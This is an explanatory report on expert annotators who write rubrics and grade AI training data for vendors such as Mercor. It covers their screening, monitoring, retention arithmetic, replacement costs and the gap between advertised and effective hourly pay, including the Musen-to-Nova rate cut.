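# Pay, transparency and retention of expert annotators who write and rate AI training data

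## Who expert annotators are and how the work reaches them

Expert annotators are people with professional or advanced academic knowledge, such as lawyers, doctors, engineers, scientists and writers, who are paid to write, grade or correct the data that AI developers use to train and test their models. Nearly all of them are freelancers. Developers such as OpenAI and Google seldom hire them directly and instead buy the data from vendors, which recruit the annotators and manage the work. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are among the largest vendors. The work is divided into projects. Each project is a batch of tasks for one client, with its own instructions, pay rate and end date.

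Generalist annotators do similar work that needs no professional qualification, usually for much less money. Many experts can return to another profession, or hope to, so a vendor cannot assume they will be available for the next project.

### One task from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a property lawyer in New York logs in to a vendor's platform, reads the instructions from the vendor's client and opens an empty task. She has to write a question that one of her own clients might ask and that current AI models are likely to get wrong. Her question is about a shop tenant who, to renew the lease, had to give written notice at least 180 days before it ended. The tenant sent an email 170 days before the end and wants to know whether it is too late. She attaches the lease.

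Next she writes a model answer, the reply she would accept from a good junior colleague. She explains that late notice normally ends the right to renew, but New York courts sometimes excuse a short delay if the tenant would forfeit money already spent on the premises and the landlord has lost nothing by waiting. She adds that the lease may also rule out notice by email. She then draws up a rubric from this answer, a written list of criteria for grading other answers to the question, with points for each criterion. Two AI models then answer the question, and she grades both answers.

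| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice came ten days late, which normally ends the right to renew | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explanation of when New York courts excuse a short delay | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Warning that the lease may not accept email | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance that the renewal is safe | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Answer B contains more law, but a tenant who relied on it could lose the shop. If the first lawyer had set the penalty at one point, the two answers would have tied. Deciding the size of the penalty takes legal judgement, which is the sort of thing the developer is paying for. A second lawyer then reviews the task, and might send it back for another round before it goes to the client if he thinks the model answer makes the courts sound too forgiving.

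*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese translation of a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a Mercor project joined by Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and content marketer. Several hundred people on the project were writing the kinds of questions that users ask chatbots. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

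*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process at OpenAI, which built a test of AI models from 1,320 professional tasks in 44 occupations. Each task includes a request and a finished piece of work, and would take a professional seven hours on average. Each went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts ranked work by humans and AI models without knowing which was which, and a single comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so an annotator and a reviewer can disagree without either being careless.

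Many projects use only part of this sequence. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for creatives* lists four kinds of work: evaluating AI output, creating the criteria for good output, testing new models with difficult prompts, and reviewing for subtle failures. A newer type of work involves AI agents, systems that carry out a job over many steps. For these, the expert may write a task for a simulated workplace. Some Mercor projects use a program called RL Studio, where each task consists of a prompt, any input files and the criteria for judging the outcome.

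Reviewers also check that a human did the work. Cox obtained internal documents on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors, and reported on them in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Reviewers look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They may not use detection software, which one document describes as unreliable, or tell the annotator what made them suspicious. Mercor removes anyone it catches using AI. One contractor told Cox about a different problem, admitting to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose.

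### Why developers moved from labelling to expert judgement

The early chatbots depended on thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote what a helpful assistant would say and scored the models' replies. According to a feature carried by 凤凰网, the resulting models sounded clever but were still too unreliable for much real work, and by about 2025 people in the industry worried that progress would stall.

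A computer can check whether code compiles and gives the right output, so a model can make repeated attempts at a programming task without human involvement. Nobody has an equivalent check for a financial analysis or an advertisement. To create one, AI developers have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field consists of.

A rubric lets developers use an expert's knowledge repeatedly in training. For example, a lawyer might write a question and the criteria for grading answers to it. The model produces many answers, a second model scores each one against her criteria, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A few hours of her work can shape many rounds of training, which helps explain why developers are willing to pay professional rates for it. A mistake in her rubric also affects all of those rounds.

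Automatic grading had not made experts redundant as of 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The researchers still recommended human comparison as the main grading method.

### The chain from developer to freelancer

The developer decides what data it wants. Mercor advises its clients to write the instruction document themselves, with a step-by-step workflow, examples of good and bad submissions, and a rubric for the reviewers, who may be other experts on the same project. The vendor finds the experts, checks them, tracks their hours and pays them. Some experts reach the vendor through another company. Katya saw a LinkedIn post by a company called Crossing Hurdles that offered copywriting from $45 an hour and led her to a page on Mercor's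 site. GDPval, which OpenAI ran as its own research, also involved vendors, whom Patwardhan and colleagues thank for their support.

Information passes from experts to the companies above them in this chain much more easily than from those companies to the experts. Mercor holds an expert's résumé, government identity document, recorded interview and working hours. It keeps the recordings partly to recommend people to potential employers. OpenAI knew enough about the GDPval experts to publish a list of their former employers, including Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Justice.

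Katya, by contrast, never learned whose AI she was training. Her managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody explained what the project was for, although Mercor itself advises clients that experts do better work when they understand the reason for it. Not all projects are this secretive. The contractors who spoke to Cox knew that OpenAI was the client. But Mercor treats prompts, project materials and client information as confidential, and experts who discuss them outside approved channels risk losing the work, so someone considering a project will find it hard to ask a person who has been on it.

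### How an expert joins

Mercor publishes its screening procedure. An applicant picks a listing, uploads a résumé and confirms the right to work. Mercor may add written or multiple-choice tests, depending on the role. The applicant then has an interview of about 20 minutes with an AI, which Mercor records and transcribes. The questions also vary by role, and some interviews include a whiteboard or a shared screen. Applicants may retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how often they did. Mercor calls this its "standard and only method for screening candidates" and gives no individual feedback.

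Katya's interviewer was a faceless male voice called Melvin. She took the page for a scam the first time and closed it. Some weeks later, still out of work, she came back and found the conversation odd but fairly pleasant. The questions drew on details in her résumé.

A successful applicant receives an offer showing the hourly rate, the start date and a weekly cap on hours. The Mercor checklist can run to a dozen steps from there:

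- The expert signs an offer letter, then a worker agreement and an agreement on confidentiality and inventions, and fills in a tax form.
- An outside firm runs a background check, usually in about five working days, and the expert may not log any hours until it is clear.
- The expert uploads an identity document and records a short selfie video, in most cases again for every new offer.
- The expert installs Insightful, a program that records working time and takes several screenshots an hour while the timer is running, and sets up an account for payment.

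Insightful does not run on phones, tablets or Chromebooks. Since July 2026 Mercor has also blocked anyone who signs in through a VPN, a service that hides a user's network location, and it makes no exceptions. If the monitoring detects idle time or forbidden tools, Mercor can cut the pay for that work, remove the expert from the project or suspend the account.

Training consists mostly of reading. Within seven days, Mercor sends an onboarding document with the project's instructions, the names of people to contact and links to Slack channels for its workers and managers. The expert then starts the first tasks. Onboarding can also go much faster. Katya received her second offer on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call scheduled for 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake.

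Getting through all this does not guarantee work. Mercor's closed advert, *Rubrics Writer / Auditor is no longer accepting applications*, directs people to a standing listing that is "not a specific job opening" and that the company keeps open even in weeks without a matching project. iMerit's *Selection & Onboarding* warns that annotators have a place on a project only once they have a signed statement of work, and that they can lose the place if they reply slowly.

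A project's entry requirements also affect what its retention rate can show about pay and treatment. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management, and its experts averaged 14 years of experience. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. If nearly all of them had stayed to the end, careful selection might explain it just as well as pay or treatment. This selection effect makes retention comparisons unreliable between vendors with different entry requirements.

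### How large the vendors are

Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying professionals to AI developers after they kept asking for them. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, co-founder Brendan Foody (2026) announced $750 million of new funding on 10 November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June and that most of the work so far has been for the leading AI developers.

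Foody also puts Mercor's network at "more than five million experts" and describes them as getting paid. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors each day, or 0.6% of five million, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Star. Different people work on different days, so more than 30,000 must be active over a whole year. Even so, most of the network is presumably people who have signed up but have no current project.

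Figures for other vendors measure different things. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that Surge AI, which many annotators know through its platform DataAnnotation, was valued at $25 billion in 2025, and that Turing, a smaller rival, is valued at $2.2 billion. Scale AI, which runs the platform Outlier, claims to have more than 700,000 annotators with degrees, according to a Verge feature excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. None of these figures separates DataAnnotation or Outlier from its parent company, and a valuation is a poor guide to how many people have work.

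Handshake, micro1 and Prolific compete for the same people. Handshake started as a job site for students and graduates, micro1 as a recruiter of software engineers, and Prolific as a service that finds participants for academic studies. Like Mercor, all three had a large pool of candidates before they sold much expert data.

### Who does the work

Some expert annotators have full-time jobs and annotate in the evenings. Remote work with flexible hours suits them, and when a project ends they lose little besides some extra income.

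Others are specialists without enough work in their own field. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler turned to AI training to pay the rent as television jobs became scarce. In the account that Longreads (2026) excerpted, four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Her managers were recent graduates. Graduates also work as annotators, particularly through Handshake, which reaches them while they are still at university.

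Other annotators come from work that AI has taken over or seems about to take over. Katya had moved from journalism into content marketing for stability, but found that AI had automated much of it. She was saving for the deposit on a flat when her first Mercor project stopped. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, mentions a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor and joked about training AI to take her job. It also mentions a motoring journalist who had lost his job in 2024.

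These circumstances help explain why people stay. A doctor with a full-time job who keeps taking projects probably likes something about them, while someone in Katya's position may keep going because they need the money for rent. A vendor that looks only at who is still active won't be able to tell them apart.

### Experts and generalists

The distinction between the two groups is clear in principle, but the same person can do both kinds of work. After Katya's copywriting project ended, her next one had her rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia or Vietnam. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone, work that no longer called for her qualifications. The terms vendors use also obscure the distinction. When Cox asked about contractors who review ChatGPT material, Mercor's spokesperson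 called them "experts", so the company's count of five million does not show how many people do work that only a professional could do.

Google's raters include both specialists and generalists. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report in which one rater described highly educated colleagues as "people with expertise" who were paid less than they were worth. An average across all raters may not describe either group well.

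Much of the evidence on annotators' pay, treatment and reasons for leaving comes from generalists or from mixed groups like this one. Some of it probably applies to experts too, since experts and generalists may wait for tasks on the same platforms and answer to the same kind of reviewer. But a tax lawyer who dislikes a project can go back to billing clients, while a generalist with no better offer may put up with it for months.

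## What retention means and what losing an expert costs

Retention is the share of annotators still working after a given time. This can mean staying on a project until it ends, staying with a vendor from one project to the next, or continuing to annotate for any vendor. A tax lawyer who leaves a project to return to her law practice may still take the vendor's next one. A client with a half-finished dataset mainly needs her to finish the project, while the vendor also wants her for later clients. AI developers as a group lose her knowledge only if she stops annotating for all of them.

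### Four ways of stopping

An annotator quits when she could continue but decides to stop. She goes inactive when she stops submitting tasks without telling anyone, sometimes because there are none to do. The vendor decides whether to remove an annotator, and the client usually decides when a project ends. Higher pay might prevent an annotator from quitting, but it can't retain one whose project has closed.

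Inactivity is the hardest of these to count because freelancers rarely resign. A vendor has to choose a cut-off, such as 30 days without a submitted task, and that choice can determine whether a surgeon who annotates only in quiet months counts as lost or retained. Inactivity can also turn into quitting. According to *Dropout Prediction in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2016), online workers who repeatedly fail to win jobs lose interest and may drop out.

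Some people quit because they expect the vendor to reject their work. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 1,134 generalists on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked whether short descriptions matched images. One group of 267 had to get at least 96% of recent test questions right and could see their own score, and 200 of them stopped working once they fell below 96%. A vendor would record 200 quits, although the acceptance rule probably caused most of them.

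Working for several vendors at once makes all of these categories harder to tell apart. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler worked on four platforms within three months. Suppose an expert like her drops vendor A because vendor B has a better project. A records an inactive expert and B records a new one, but no annotator has left the field. If she returns to A when B's project ends, she has left each vendor once, though she may never have stopped annotating. Adding up the vendors' figures would overstate both how many annotators there are and how many have left.

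*The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (Oxford Economics, 2025), a report on Scale AI's website, adjusts for this overlap in its estimate that the industry gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a way to earn money in 2024. Of the annotators surveyed for the report, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree and 94% reported other professional or academic activities. When many of them go a month without annotating, they may just be busy with those other activities.

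### The arithmetic of leaving

Suppose a vendor has N active annotators and a constant share h of them leaves each month. To keep the pool the same size, the vendor must replace hN people a month. The size of a steady pool equals the number of people who join each month multiplied by their average stay in months, so the average stay is N/(hN) = 1/h months.

If 10% of the vendor's 200 experts leave each month, it has to replace 20 people a month, and the average expert stays for ten months. Of a group who joined together, 28% are still there after a year (0.9¹²). Cutting the monthly leaving rate to 5% would double the average stay and halve the number of replacements.

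The result depends heavily on who counts as a leaver. In a hypothetical month at this vendor, one project with 50 people ends:

| What happened | People | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | 8 | 4% |
| Removed by the vendor | 2 | 1% |
| Project ended, moved to another project | 35 | 17.5% |
| Project ended, no other project available | 15 | 7.5% |

If the vendor counts all 60 as leavers, it gets a leaving rate of 30% and an expected stay of just over three months. But 35 of them still work for it, so the rate for the vendor as a whole is 12.5%. Only eight people quit, a rate of 4%, which would give an expected stay of 25 months if nobody left for any other reason. A manager who took the 30% as a sign of unhappiness might raise everyone's pay, when the larger problem was finding work for 15 people who wanted it. The vendor doesn't need to replace those 15 unless a new project comes in.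 The opposite mistake is to count everyone with an open account as retained.

In *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) applied the constant-rate model to generalists. They posted a short survey on Mechanical Turk every 15 minutes for 28 months, reached 39,461 people, and measured how the overlap between samples shrank as the time between them grew. They estimated a half-life of 404 days, meaning half of any group would leave in that time. That corresponds to a leaving rate of about 5% a month and an average stay of about 19 months.

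People differ a lot in how likely they are to leave, so a constant rate is only a convenient assumption. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (2017) describes a large marketplace where 52.7% of workers were active on only one day and a small group did most of the work. If 100 people in a pool leave at 50% a month and another 100 at 2%, 52 of the 200 leave in the first month. That is a rate of 26%, which suggests an expected stay of under four months, but the first group can expect to stay two months and the second 50. A vendor would learn more from separate rates for newcomers and established experts.

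Retention rates would also be more useful if they weighted people by the work they do. In three sets of image annotations that Hata and colleagues studied, the busiest fifth of workers completed about 90% of the tasks. A project like that could lose the less active half of its annotators with little effect on output, but could fall badly behind if a few of the busiest left.

Surveys of current workers miss people who quit early, so the average tenure they report is not the expected stay of someone who joins today. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) reports that Mechanical Turk workers had been on the platform for 29.4 months on average, and Prolific participants for 16.9.

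### What a replacement costs

Replacing an expert involves finding and testing candidates, training the one chosen, and accepting slower or weaker work at first. If each test costs T and a share p of the candidates tested pass and get a place, testing costs T/p per new expert.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor spends $300 to find an expert, $150 to test six candidates at $25 each, and $300 to train the new expert for five hours at $60 an hour. During her first 40 paid hours, she produces three quarters of what her predecessor did, so the vendor loses ten hours' output, worth $600. Replacing one expert therefore costs $1,350, or $27,000 a month for a vendor that loses 20 experts a month. Extra time for reviewers would raise the total. The lost output is the largest item and the least likely to appear in a vendor's accounts.

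Nobody seems to have published a measured total cost of losing an expert annotator. Careerflow's *How to Build a High-Quality Human Annotation Workforce* says a new annotator needs "weeks or months" to match an experienced one, but that is a marketing claim. Some parts of the cost are better documented.

Some vendors can find some kinds of expert at little cost. According to TBPN Digest's *Handshake CEO Garrett Lord* (2025), Handshake has no acquisition costs because students and graduates already use its job site. Yet in its job advert *Recruiter*, Handshake seeks staff for "high-volume recruiting in law, medicine, finance, and other specialized fields". Recruiters have to seek out practising doctors, who are less likely than physics students to have a profile on the site already.

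micro1 reports that it vetted 120 candidates in three weeks to choose a team of 20 business experts, or six candidates for each place. The ratio can be similar in less exclusive work. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) reports that 648 of 1,698 people recruited to find faults in computer code passed the qualifying test, and that many of those never finished a task. An automated interview like Mercor's makes each extra candidate cheap for the vendor, but candidates still give up their own time whether or not they get a place.

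The replacement may also be a weaker annotator than the person who left. For *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), researchers recruited generalists on Prolific in several rounds to mark paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks and took longer, and the researchers could not explain why. Perhaps the most eager and able people respond first. If so, a vendor that has already contacted every tax specialist it knows will pay more for the next one, whose work may be worse.

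Expert networks, which arrange paid calls between investors and people who know an industry, also have trouble retaining experts. In Sacra's *Office Hours Eliminates Expert Churn*, Joe Kim, who runs a network called Office Hours, says poor retention of good experts is among the core costs of traditional networks. Kim sells a remedy, so he has an interest in emphasizing the problem. Losing an expert could well cost an annotation vendor more, because a rubric project requires much more training than a one-hour call.

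### Whether annotators improve with experience

How much early work suffers depends on how much annotators learn. The closest evidence on experts comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 people labelled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other fifteen were adolescents, parents and teachers. Over four weeks, each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the same 30 again from scratch.

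The average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, or about 11%. The experts also listed more possible consequences per text, 3.27 at the end compared with 2.28 at the start, while the non-experts barely changed. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement among the non-experts fell slightly. The researchers then showed an AI model 30 labelled examples and tested it on the remaining dialogues. It scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones.

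The study was small, and it had no control group that skipped the 175 texts in between. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same 30 dialogues twice, or from a session between rounds in which the researchers answered questions. The annotators also found the work more demanding at the end, and their average workload score on the researchers' questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6.

Generalists on simpler tasks mostly got faster, while their accuracy hardly changed. Hata and colleagues followed Mechanical Turk workers who each completed at least 100 image tasks, over periods of three to nine months. Accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% in describing images and from 88.1% to 89.0% in checking other people's answers. The time per check fell by about a quarter, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. The workers' wording became slightly more repetitive.

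Because quality was so stable, a worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average. This suggests that a vendor can tell quite early whether a replacement is accurate enough. But five tasks might be most of a week's work for an expert whose tasks take several hours each.

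Annotators can also get faster without getting better. The three annotators in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) sorted tweets by sentiment. Their median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds to under nine, but they confused negative with neutral more in the later batches and increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. In *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023), by contrast, annotators' F1 scores, which penalise both missed and wrong labels, rose by 6.79 points between training and the last three rounds, or by 9.19 when software suggested labels. There is probably more to learn about labelling ambiguous images than short tweets.

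Comparisons between people who did a lot of work and people who did a little are less reliable. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) reported an average F1 score of 0.764 for all workers and 0.791 for those who marked diseases in at least 100 abstracts. Practice could explain the difference, but so could better workers being more likely to continue.

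None of these studies followed lawyers writing rubrics. A lawyer on such a project already knows the law, but she has to learn the client's instructions, how its models fail and what the reviewers will accept. Much of that knowledge loses its value when the project ends, so losing her halfway through should cost more than losing her between projects.

### What vendors say about keeping experts

Prolific puts the most emphasis on long-standing participants. In *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, an interview with Asplund, White says Prolific has about 200,000 active participants, many of whom have been there for years. Prolific keeps a long waiting list and admits people as demand grows, so that existing participants find enough studies. White argues for retention on commercial grounds, saying that customers are sticky and "our participants need to be sticky too".

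Prolific publishes retention figures for individual studies, including 90% over 30 days with 300 participants, 82% over four weekly sessions with 2,500, and 66% over 60 daily sessions with 1,005. Prolific chose these as examples of what researchers have achieved, and its help page for researchers gives a drop-out range of 0% to 50%. Someone who drops out of a study may still use Prolific every day, so these figures don't measure the rate at which people leave the platform.

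In *Big things*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2025), promises to invest in "retaining top performers who drive disproportionate value", but does not say how many of them leave. The idea that top performers contribute disproportionately fits the uneven distribution of work on Mechanical Turk.

The only retention figure for freelance experts comes from micro1, which claims 95% for the business project described above. The team grew from 20 people to 24, so 95% could mean that one person left. micro1 doesn't say what period the figure covers. At the same rate, 54% of the team would remain after a year if the figure covers only the one-month pilot, or about 90% if it covers six months. micro1 also regularly surveys its experts and combines the answers into a score, according to its *Happiness Index*. It pays a quarterly bonus to experts who stay active.

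Companies that employ their annotators report high retention too. iMerit claims over 90%, and Kili Technology says its partner PFAI, which uses permanent contracts, has turnover below 5%. Employees usually keep their jobs when a project ends, so these figures don't capture the most common interruption in a freelancer's work. No vendor named here appears to publish the share of its freelance experts who leave each month, let alone separate those who quit from those who were removed or whose projects ended.

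### Experts who return and people who are new

Most projects are short, so a vendor may not need its experts to work continuously, but it does need them to return when it has suitable work. USVC's *Investing in Mercor*, written by an investor in the company, counts Mercor's huge pool of experts as a strength, although most of them are idle at any one time. On this view, an idle expert who answers the next invitation counts as retained.

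*Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* gives some support for this. It reports on 331 people who answered a survey about vaccination in 2018. A year later, 262 were still active on Prolific, and 254 of those answered a follow-up survey, most within a day of its opening. All but eight of the people who did not return had left the platform. A vendor with the same 77% return rate would have to invite about 65 former experts to fill 50 places.

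Getting people to return several times is harder. In *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, an experiment with 1,798 Prolific participants, 80% completed all five sessions when the sessions were a week apart, but only 50% did when they were four weeks apart. The longer gap also stretched the study from four weeks to sixteen. Assuming everyone counted attended the first session, the weekly loss was about 5% in the first group and 4% in the second, so the lower completion rate may be due more to the length of the study than to the gap between sessions. Prolific's *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies* links each additional 1,000 approved submissions to 23% higher odds of finishing, probably because people with more submissions were already inclined to come back.

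Answering a survey again takes minutes, but an expert who returns to a vendor may face new instructions, new tests and another identity check, and may have found other work in the meantime. A vendor that relies on experts returning will tend to keep those who need the income least, since people who live on annotation work cannot wait months for the next project. Continuity also matters within a project, because being able to call experts next year does not help a client who loses half of them midway.

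The client may prefer new people. White says that AI developers with their own annotators come to Prolific for second opinions, or for groups they lack in-house. White is selling that service, but the concern behind it is real. The sentiment annotators fell into runs of the same label, and Hata and colleagues judged that about 7% of the people describing images did the minimum, writing phrases that would fit almost any picture. If annotators who have worked together for months come to share a blind spot, their agreement will look like good work even where they are wrong.

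The average loss of variety was small, however. By the end, a typical worker on the image descriptions used about two fewer distinct word pairs per task, out of 42. New recruits also have drawbacks, as the later rounds of the paraphrase study showed. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which draws on a study that brought fact-checkers back repeatedly and added novices for comparison, recommends that platforms let researchers recruit both returning and new workers. A vendor can do something similar by keeping a core of experts on each project and adding a few who have worked only on its projects for other clients. This would save most of the cost of finding and testing new people.

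## Pay levels and what an hour of work earns

*Human Labor Behind AI*, a conference paper on Mercor, examined 223 of the company's postings on 7 December 2025 and found an average rate of $74 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Generalists earn far less. A US survey of mostly lower-paid data workers found a median of $15 an hour.

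### Advertised rates by field and region

Qualifications explain only part of the range in pay. gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* quotes one Mercor listing offering finance experts $150 an hour and another offering biology PhDs with laboratory experience $60 to $80. Basketball fans, commentators and former players could get $45 to $70 an hour for watching games and judging an AI's analysis of them. Rates probably depend less on years of study than on what clients need that month and what people with that knowledge could earn elsewhere.

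The choice of vendor matters too. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise on their own job boards. On 4 December 2026 there were 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate, and the gaps between platforms in the same field were wide:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
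| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

These medians include roles in every country, which probably accounts for some of the gaps. In a broader category that combines law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median of $300 was 25 times Welo Data's, partly because the two companies hire in different places. Among roles open to US residents, Surge AI's median was still 12.5 times Volga Partners'. For the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Platforms may want different levels of seniority under the same label, so these are not quite the same jobs. Even so, a lawyer who signs up with the first vendor she finds could easily earn a fraction of what another would offer.

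Pay differs even more between countries when the comparison includes generalists. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. Specialists in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but this work was rare and hard to get. Most interviewees did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally earned as little as A$6 a day.

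### Why a posted rate is not average pay

The $400 an hour advertised to civil rights attorneys is a maximum, and a particular attorney may get a lower offer or none. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour on a data project as another contractor earned in a week.

An average across postings has a different problem, because it ignores how many people each posting hires. Suppose a vendor has one listing at $200 an hour that hires five doctors and another at $21 that hires 500 generalists. The average listing offers $110.50 an hour, but the people hired earn an average of $22.77. The Mercor average of $74 could be well above or below what its typical annotator earns, depending on which listings hired the most people.

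A high hourly rate can also apply to very little work. One of the Mercor listings that gadallon quotes offered doctors and physician assistants $200 an hour for a survey lasting 30 to 45 minutes, so the whole job paid $100 to $150.

Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, from November 2025, reports that Mercor, by its own figures, managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had put the average rate at $95 an hour and said that rivals such as Scale and Surge paid about $30. At $95, the average contractor would have worked for just over half an hour a day. Both figures could be right if many of the 30,000 had little or no work on a given day, or if Foody's average gave too much weight to small, well-paid projects. Either way, multiplying $95 by the hours in a normal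 working week would greatly overstate what most of them took home.

### Effective hourly pay

Effective hourly pay is total earnings divided by all the hours a person gives to the work, including unpaid waiting, tests and training. For someone with P paid hours at a rate of w and U unpaid hours, it is:

effective hourly pay = wP / (P + U)

The $15 median comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $435. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% of all respondents spent more than eight. If this time is unpaid, three hours of waiting spreads the $435 over 32 hours and lowers effective pay to about $13.60 an hour. Eight hours of waiting lowers it to about $11.80, more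 than a fifth below the nominal rate.

The two medians come from separate questions, so this calculation may not describe any one respondent. It also doesn't apply to the 30% who said they were paid while no tasks were available. But it leaves out unpaid training, which would lower the result further.

Workers on some international platforms spend even more time waiting and searching for work. A 2023 study by Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms' working conditions, covered 250 workers on the five platforms that AI companies used most to find gig workers, according to TIME. They spent 26.8% of their time looking and applying for work and taking unpaid tests. Their effective pay was $2.15 an hour, which implies about $2.94 for each paid hour.

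An expert's unpaid time tends to come at the start. Imagine an engineer who accepts a project at $80 an hour. She spends an hour on the application and interview, two hours on tests and five hours reading instructions and training, all of it unpaid. What she really earns depends on how long the project lasts:

| Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Earnings | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | $800 | $44.44 |
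| 40 | 8 | $3,200 | $66.67 |
| 200 | 8 | $16,000 | $76.92 |

If she had also spent three hours on each of two unsuccessful applications, the 40-hour project would have earned her $59.26 an hour. A project at $60 an hour with paid training and no tests would have been slightly better for her, although it would look much worse in a list of vacancies. If a client cancels an $80-an-hour project after ten hours, that in effect cuts her hourly pay by almost half.

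Once the engineer has finished her training, she has a reason to stay, because moving would mean more unpaid training. Suppose a rival offers $90 an hour for the next 40 hours of work, after another eight hours of unpaid training. She would average $75 an hour, and the rival would have to pay $96 to match the $80 she already gets. Little of what she has learned would help her there. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes the skills from such training as mostly useless outside the project, and quotes the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who says workers train themselves "on their time and on their own dime".

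### Musen and Nova

In November 2025, Mercor closed Musen, a generalist project that paid $21 an hour, and offered its annotators similar work at a lower rate. More than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak. They reviewed video and audio from Reels, the short video service on Facebook and Instagram, to train AI to recognise people and products. Mercor did not officially identify the client, but the contractors understood that it was Meta.

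Forbes (2025) interviewed five of them. Contractors had complained of pauses and fewer hours than promised, but in October managers told them to expect work until at least December. Then they learned by email that the project was over, and they were locked out of the Slack group where they had shared news about it. They gathered on Reddit to work out what had happened. Within hours, Mercor was inviting some of them to a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour.

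The first email cited "project scope changes", according to Business Insider. The second promised steadier work and higher weekly caps on hours, and said Mercor had chosen the $16 rate to "offer greater earning stability and consistent access to work". A company spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate but would not say which details were wrong. Mercor also said it had made clear throughout that the work was temporary. Ngo (2025) reports in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* that Foody gave the same defence.

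The rate had fallen by 24%, so a contractor would have to work 31% more paid hours to keep the same weekly income, just over 26 hours instead of 20, for example. Mercor's argument is stronger if Musen's interruptions had left people waiting at their computers without pay. A contractor who waited 19 unpaid minutes for every paid hour at $21 would effectively earn $16 an hour, the same as on a $16 project with no waiting. Neither Mercor nor its contractors have published the hours that would settle this.

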